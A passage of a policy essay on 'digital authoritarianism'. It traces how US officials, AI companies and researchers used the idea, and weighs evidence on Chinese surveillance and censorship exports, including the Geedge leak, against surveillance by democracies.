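The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018, extended the idea of a democratic model to the use of AI for national security. Its chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, told Congress that the United States had to present such a model "in the face of digital authoritarianism", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). In its final report of March 2021, the commission called AI critical for intelligence agencies and law enforcement, and said that public trust in such uses depended on respect for privacy and civil liberties. It wanted privacy standards built into AI "so that democracies can responsibly use AI tools for national security purposes", as quoted by The Washington Times (2021). It also asked for $40 billion in government spending as a "modest down payment".

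Shahbaz had listed national security among the temptations that might lead democracies astray, while the commission treated it as a purpose that a democratic model should serve. The two positions are compatible if the safeguards work, but they reflect different worries, which is easy to miss because Shahbaz and the commission use the same phrase.

The Biden administration used the term in its diplomacy. In April 2022 the United States and about 60 partners issued the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a nonbinding promise to avoid internet shutdowns and not to use algorithms for unlawful surveillance or social scoring. The White House presented it as a response to rising digital authoritarianism, which it described as censorship, election interference and disinformation by states. In its National Security Strategy that October, the administration promised to oppose digital authoritarianism,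 in a passage that also covered commercial spyware. Neither document cites research, so neither can be used to trace the idea to Freedom House. In May 2024 the State Department organized its international digital strategy around "digital solidarity", the idea that countries which respect rights should help each other with security, infrastructure and rules. This was another version of the alternative Shahbaz had asked for, though the similarity doesn't show that the department drew on his work.

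Laura Cunningham (2024), in *Cyberspace Under Threat in the Era of Rising Authoritarianism and Global Competition*, told a Senate subcommittee that the world faced a "normative contest" over whether governments use technology for control or for freedom. Cunningham was president of the Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that uses US government money to pay for tools against censorship and surveillance. She cited Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net* for the record level of online censorship, and the organization's 2023 findings for the spread of automated removal. She said there was no longer a meaningful difference between digital authoritarianism and any other kind. She may have been right about how dictatorships work, but if the term applies to all of them, it no longer distinguishes some from others.

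Cunningham's evidence also makes it harder to focus on China alone. Research her fund supported found that more than 110 countries had bought, imitated or received training in information controls from China or Russia over a decade. At least 75 had acquired commercial spyware, and the best-known seller, NSO Group, is based in Israel, a democracy.

Her main proposal was to make repression more expensive. If activists in different countries quickly share what they learn about an attack, a costly piece of spyware might work for days instead of years. She also wanted more money for tools that get around censorship. Her own organization would have benefited, but its tools were widely used. Its VPNs, which let people reach blocked websites, had more than 45 million users a month.

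### "Democratic AI" as a business argument

AI companies made the contest between democratic and authoritarian models part of their case for rapid growth. In a *Washington Post* op-ed in July 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the world's only options were AI led by the United States and its allies or an authoritarian version. He called for better security, more data centers and power plants, clear rules on exports, and new international institutions. Altman wanted democracies to win mostly by building faster, which would also help OpenAI, whereas Shahbaz had wanted them to prove their model partly by restraining their own surveillance.

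In May 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help governments build data centers and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. The company described this as spreading democratic AI, which it defined partly by the principle that governments should not use AI to amass control. The first partner it announced was the United Arab Emirates, a country that Freedom House rated Not Free. Emirati media staff had attended one of the Chinese seminars on Shahbaz's list, and Dubai had used Chinese technology in a project to replace police officers with cameras and facial recognition. The deal was a victory for the democratic side if the contest is about whose technology a country buys, but an American data center does not by itself change much about how a government treats people.

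Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a fuller strategy in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, deny chips to rivals and use its lead in AI to gain military superiority. It would then share the benefits with countries that joined. In "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, Amodei still put the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize or entrench power, but he paid more attention to abuses by democracies. He also warned about AI companies, including his own, and wanted firm limits on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda.

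That brought him closer to Shahbaz's 2018 position. He may not have got the idea from Shahbaz, since it had been circulating in Washington for years. Both executives also had a commercial interest in export controls and public support for American AI. That interest is a reason to check whether a proposal protects anyone's rights or only an American lead, but not a reason to dismiss their arguments.

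### Censorship and retreat after January 2025

Under the second Trump administration, some of the government's own work against foreign propaganda drew accusations of censorship. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Censorship Industrial Complex* (2025) records a subcommittee hearing on April 1, 2025, at which the chairman, Bill Huizenga, accused the State Department's Global Engagement Center of using its grantees to help silence Americans, especially conservatives. The center had been set up to counter foreign disinformation. Congress had ended it in December 2024, but the department had moved its work to a new office.

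The journalist Matt Taibbi, who had searched Twitter's internal documents, gave the most concrete account. The Election Integrity Partnership, a Stanford-based project that worked with the center, had sent platforms complaints about posts on the 2020 election, often recommending that they remove the posts or limit their reach. Nina Jankowicz, whom the Biden administration had chosen to lead a disinformation board, called the censorship charge a fiction. "Research is speech, government funded or not," she said. The senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, replied that the Trump administration was the real censor because it had barred the Associated Press from the Oval Office and arrested foreign students who had protested or written an op-ed.

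The dispute is about whether the platforms were free to ignore the complaints. The German law that Shahbaz criticized in 2018 exposed them to large fines. The recommendations Taibbi described are much weaker, although a request from a group with government partners may still put some pressure on them. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in a related case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, lacked standing, which left the constitutional question open.

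The administration had already cut much of the funding for democracy work abroad. The cuts included a grant to Freedom House, which lost most of its research staff as a result. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had warned of digital authoritarianism in 2018, closed the office that had succeeded the Global Engagement Center. The Open Technology Fund nearly lost its grant too, but the government backed down after the fund sued. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organizations, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments founded in 2011 to defend human rights on the internet.

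The rivalry with China continued in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, and for resisting Chinese influence in standards bodies, including on facial recognition. It also called for testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and removing references to misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risk. Menendez's staff had raised similar concerns about exports and standards. The plan gave no comparable weight to Shahbaz's other demand, that democracies submit their own use of AI to human rights assessments.

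It is unclear how often US officials and members of Congress still use the term "digital authoritarianism" in 2026. The government has kept only some of the policies that went under that name. It still competes with Chinese technology abroad, but it has cut much of its funding for promoting internet freedom and left the main coalition through which it did so.

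## Objections to the framing and the evidence on them

American policymakers opposing digital authoritarianism have mostly assumed that Chinese exports make other countries more repressive. Critics doubt this. They also object that the focus on China excuses surveillance by democracies and helps American technology companies avoid regulation.

### Chinese supply and local demand

In February 2020, Weiss expanded on her testimony to Congress in *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism*, an essay in War on the Rocks. She agreed that China subsidizes and sells surveillance technology, but argued that demand for it and its use depend more on local politics than on Chinese strategy. It is hard to blame the technology for a country's decline, because governments that buy it may differ from those that turn it down, for example because they were already planning a crackdown. They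 might also have been just as repressive without it, using older methods. Her logic has held up better than one of her examples, Myanmar, which she named as a country that had become more liberal a year before its army seized power.

Sheena Greitens's *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020) examines which countries buy Chinese surveillance technology. She counted only platforms that bring together cameras, criminal records and other data in a police command center, and found them in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. Her count is far higher than Shahbaz's 18, partly because it covers more countries and years. In her data, countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to have a Chinese platform, while how democratic a country was made little difference.

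The largest study of the trade, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023), partly contradicts her. It covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The economists compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics. Autocracies don't buy more Chinese robots, so they aren't simply buying more of everything from China. Compared with mature democracies, autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China than the pattern for other technologies would predict. American exports showed no such difference. The margin of error on the Chinese figure is about 20 points either way, so the difference could be small.

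Both findings can be true. In raw numbers, China's deals divide almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries, which is roughly what Greitens found. The tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies appears once Beraja and colleagues adjust for wealth and distance and compare AI with other goods.

Their evidence on timing supports Weiss. Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Purchases did not rise before the unrest. Chinese investment in construction did not rise after it either, so a general increase in Chinese interest in these countries is a poor explanation for the purchases. The estimates are only around the usual threshold for statistical significance, but they fit the idea that governments buy this technology when unrest frightens them.

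The study does not establish that the purchases made these countries less free. Elections became less fair in countries that bought Chinese AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues suggest that both the purchases and the decline may result from a government's decision to tighten control, which is the first of Weiss's two problems. Purchases of American AI during unrest were associated with a decline of similar size, though that estimate is less certain. Beraja and colleagues also found that 1 of 21 heavy buyers of Chinese AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light buyers. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

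They also could not test whether Beijing subsidizes sales to autocracies, which would be better evidence of its intentions than the number of deals. Greitens describes one case in which the Chinese state's role is clear. In 2018 the Philippines agreed to buy a 12,000-camera system to reduce crime by 15 percent, and a Chinese state bank agreed to lend about 94 percent of the cost. The Philippine government wanted the cameras, but it might not have ordered so many without the loan. Philippine legislators then objected to the privacy and security risks, and the interior secretary promised that only Filipinos would handle the data.

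### Did a training course produce Vietnam's law?

Shahbaz's best example of Chinese influence was the Chinese-style cybersecurity law that Vietnam passed in June 2018, after its officials' training in April 2017. The timing weakens the inference that the training led to the law. According to The Vietnamese's *Vietnam's Cybersecurity Draft Law* (2017), Vietnam's National Assembly put the law on its agenda in July 2016, nine months before the training and four months before China passed its own law. The Ministry of Public Security sent the government a proposal in June 2017, five days after the Chinese law took effect. By then the Chinese text had been public for months, so the ministry could have copied it without the training.

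The law also had domestic origins. Ha, Nguyen and Nagaoka recount in *10 things to know about the Cybersecurity Law in Vietnam* that it went through more than a dozen drafts, and that some people worried it would overlap with an information security law in force since July 2016. The opposition group Viet Tan argued that the authorities had simply taken language from the penal code and from indictments of activists and applied it to the internet. But the press freedom group RSF published a comment that Chinese help with designing and equipping Vietnam's cybersecurity infrastructure could not be ruled out, and an analysis in The Diplomat concluded that Vietnam was trying to follow China. It is plausible that Vietnam imitated China, but that is a weaker claim than saying the training caused the law.

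The successive drafts would be the best evidence. There would be a strong case that the training influenced important provisions if they first appeared after April 2017, matched the course materials more closely than they matched the published Chinese law, and were written with help from people who took the course. If the same provisions were already in a draft from 2016, the training could not explain them.

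Researchers could also test whether the 36 countries on Shahbaz's list that attended trainings passed laws like China's sooner and more often than the 28 that did not attend, leaving out China. They would have to match countries by type of government and earlier laws, because Beijing may invite officials who already want such a law. The effect may be small, since the political scientist Maria Repnikova, whose research War on the Rocks cites, found that the trainings are more about showing off China's success than about teaching foreigners how to copy it.

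### The Geedge leak

Much better evidence of Chinese supply emerged on September 11, 2025. Wu reports in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that more than 500 gigabytes of code, work logs and internal messages leaked that day from the Chinese company Geedge Networks and a state laboratory. Geedge's founder, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall. Foreign governments buy a similar system from his company and have internet providers install it. The system can block websites and apps, detect tools that get around censorship, cut off whole regions and locate individual users.

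The leak identified Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as customers, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Geedge's staff in China managed the systems remotely, and the company shared data on its customers' internet users with students at the laboratory, which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to a speech mentioned in slides presented at the IETF, a body that sets technical standards for the internet, Fang started Geedge to market the firewall technology as part of the Belt and Road Initiative. This hardly seems like ordinary private business. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* concludes that Beijing is "systematically equipping foreign governments" to reproduce its system.

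The customers, however, bought the Chinese technology for their own purposes. Geedge began work in Ethiopia around 2021, after war broke out in Tigray. It began work in Myanmar two years after the coup and helped the junta block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. Pakistan had been running a firewall with equipment from a Canadian company, Sandvine, since 2018, and turned to Geedge when Sandvine left in 2023. Pakistan's regulator has acknowledged blocking content more than 100,000 times, on grounds that included morality and incitement of hatred.

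Researchers may soon be able to check how far this is true elsewhere. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, extracted 6.9 million domain names from the leak and compared them with the lists that censorship researchers normally use. If Geedge's customers mostly block sites of local importance, the company is exporting the capability to censor, but if their lists resemble China's, it is also exporting Beijing's choices about what to censor.

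The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) describes an "interplay between Chinese state strategy and local political environments". This account fits the evidence better than the simplest version of either side's argument. Local politics explain a good deal about who buys surveillance technology and when. Chinese suppliers can still make repression cheaper and more effective, which is a serious harm even if they did not create the wish to repress.

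### Surveillance by democracies, and with their help

Pakistan's system also counts against the view that digital authoritarianism is Chinese. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) reports that the new firewall uses components from the American company Niagara Networks and the French company Thales. A separate phone-tapping system, which lets the authorities spy on more than four million people at once, uses technology from the German company Utimaco that arrived through a company in the United Arab Emirates. Niagara told Reuters that it follows US export rules and does not know who ends up using its products, according to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*. Thales said its software only manages licenses and that Geedge's product would work without it. That is a reasonable defense of Thales, but Utimaco's technology does the actual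 interception.

In *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere* (2018), the political scientists Glasius and Michaelsen had already proposed studying such cases through practices, meaning sustained patterns of action by organizations, instead of sorting countries into democracies and autocracies. They call a practice illiberal if it violates a person's autonomy and dignity, as arbitrary surveillance does, and authoritarian if it sabotages accountability, as organized secrecy and disinformation do. They count violations of free expression as both.

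Their main example is the US National Security Agency, which secretly collected huge amounts of data under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama, with help from British and Australian agencies and private companies. They consider mass surveillance of private communications inherently arbitrary because it is carried out without showing grounds to suspect each person. If we started from regime types, the program would look like a lapse by a democracy, and we might miss the foreign agencies and companies that took part. Hintz and Milan (2018), in *Through a glass, darkly*, go further and call surveillance based on mass data a "Western" authoritarian practice.

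The Carnegie Endowment's 2019 index of AI surveillance, compiled by Steven Feldstein, supports the objection that the framing should include democracies. He found the technology in 75 of 176 countries, including 51 percent of liberal democracies but only 37 percent of closed autocracies. Democracies are richer on average, which probably explains much of the difference. The index also recorded whether a country had the technology, not whether the government abused it, so a camera with facial recognition would count the same in Venice as in Xinjiang.

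Western companies also helped to build China's surveillance system, which makes it awkward to describe technology policy as a contest between two separate systems. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported, based on leaked documents and interviews, that American companies had played a large part in designing and equipping China's police surveillance. IBM, for example, had worked with a Chinese defense contractor on policing systems, and a former IBM partner later sold software to police in Xinjiang. The companies generally replied that they had obeyed the law.

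Shahbaz's defenders can reply that the political system determines what happens after the data are collected. Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA led to lawsuits, hostile press coverage and a 2015 law that ended the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Uyghurs in Xinjiang have no such recourse. Glasius and Michaelsen themselves say that research on regime types is not obsolete. But the reforms after Snowden's leaks protected foreigners far less than Americans, so the reply is strongest when it is about people watched by the democracy they live in.

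*Freedom on the Net* is closer to their approach than its labels suggest, since its 21 questions are mostly about practices, and Shahbaz criticized democracies by name. Its main gap is what countries and their companies do abroad, because it scores only what users experience inside each country. Pakistan can lose points for tapping phones, but Germany loses none for the German company that supplied the equipment. China likewise loses none for its exports, which Shahbaz had to describe separately from the scores.

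Another complaint about Western bias is that the framing treats African and Asian governments as doing little more than choosing a patron. Iginio Gagliardone, who teaches in Johannesburg, has argued that African states used China's offers for their own development projects. In 2023 the African Digital Rights Network, a group of mostly African researchers, traced surveillance contracts in five countries to suppliers in China, Europe, Israel and the United States. These accounts give the governments that bought the technology more agency, and more of the blame, than the idea of a contest between Chinese and Western models does. Their citizens may have had as little say in the purchases as the Zimbabweans whose facial data CloudWalk sought.

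### Does Freedom House favor US allies?

Freedom House receives funding from the State Department, which gives critics a reason to suspect that it rates US allies too favorably. In 2016, the political scientist Nils Steiner tested this by checking whether the gaps between Freedom House's ratings and other measures of democracy were related to countries' relations with the United States. He found strong evidence of a bias toward US allies before 1988, and weaker, mixed evidence after that. His method would underestimate the bias if the other measures shared it.

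Steiner tested *Freedom in the World*, so his result does not apply to *Freedom on the Net*, which began in 2009 and uses different questions. No one seems to have published an equivalent test of the newer index. In the 2018 ranking that came with Shahbaz's essay, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, all close US partners, ranked worse than Russia and Venezuela, so crude favoritism is unlikely. Freedom House could still be giving US allies a few points more than they deserve. To find out, someone would have to compare its scores with an independent measure, such as the expert ratings of internet censorship from the V-Dem project in Sweden, and check whether the differences follow US alliances.

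### Technology policy as security policy

Securitization means treating an issue as a security threat, which changes who decides about it and which measures seem justified. Shahbaz did some of this when he called Beijing's efforts an existential threat to the open internet, although he mostly asked for ordinary legislation. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, has argued since at least 2023 that talk of an AI race with China protects companies from regulation, because if rules slow American companies and let China win, any privacy or competition law looks like a danger to the country. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the institute argued that companies now also use the race to win government support.

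Some opponents of state AI laws have cited competition with China as a reason to block them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws, and some supporters said the ban was necessary to beat China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump returned to the idea in November, warning that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced the states' rules. In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. He stated in the order that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and that its companies had to be free of burdensome regulation to win.

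The president singled out Colorado's law, among others. As passed in 2024, it required impact assessments for AI systems that make important decisions about people, an explanation when a decision goes against someone, and a chance to appeal, to a human if possible. Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson had asked for almost exactly these protections in 2023. So the president used competition with an authoritarian rival as an argument against the kind of law that was supposed to distinguish the democratic model. He could also point to companies' complaints about the cost of following 50 different sets of rules, and the Senate vote shows that the argument from competition does not always work.

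There is less evidence that the contest encourages surveillance at home. A 2019 presentation for the National Security Commission on AI called mass surveillance a "killer application" for deep learning and counted the Chinese government's use of facial recognition among China's advantages. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, obtained the slides under freedom of information law. The slides did not recommend that the United States do the same, and the commission's final report asked for privacy safeguards. But someone who thinks mainly about winning could plausibly come to see abusive surveillance as an advantage.

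Freedom House can answer that its recommendations on Section 702 and on agencies' purchases of personal data would reduce the government's power over its own citizens if Congress followed them. That is a good defense of Shahbaz, but governments can adopt the advice about China and ignore the rest, as the second Trump administration has largely done.

Export controls on surveillance tools are a harder case because they use national security measures to protect human rights. European rules restrict such exports on human rights grounds, and CSET's *Designing Alternatives to China's Surveillance State* recommends research on privacy-preserving facial recognition and proposals to rival China's at the UN's telecommunications agency. Beraja and colleagues suggest borrowing from rules on goods made with child labor and on technology with both civilian and military uses. One test of whether a control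 is really about rights is whether it also applies to friendly governments. The United States passed that test in February 2024, when it put Sandvine on a trade blacklist for helping Egypt, a close partner, monitor and censor the internet. Within months, Sandvine promised to leave more than 50 countries, and the United States took it off the list.

Pakistan shows the limits of this approach. Global Voices attributes Sandvine's exit to US sanctions pressure, but the company left in 2023, before it was blacklisted, so it was at most responding to a threat. Pakistan replaced it with Geedge and got a more powerful firewall. Refusing to take part in repression may be reason enough for Western governments to impose controls, but they cannot count on controls to reduce repression while a Chinese company is ready to take over the contract. Western governments have more leverage over Pakistan's phone-tapping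 system, whose main supplier is German. When Amnesty International wrote to Germany's export control office about its findings, the office acknowledged the letter but did not answer the questions.
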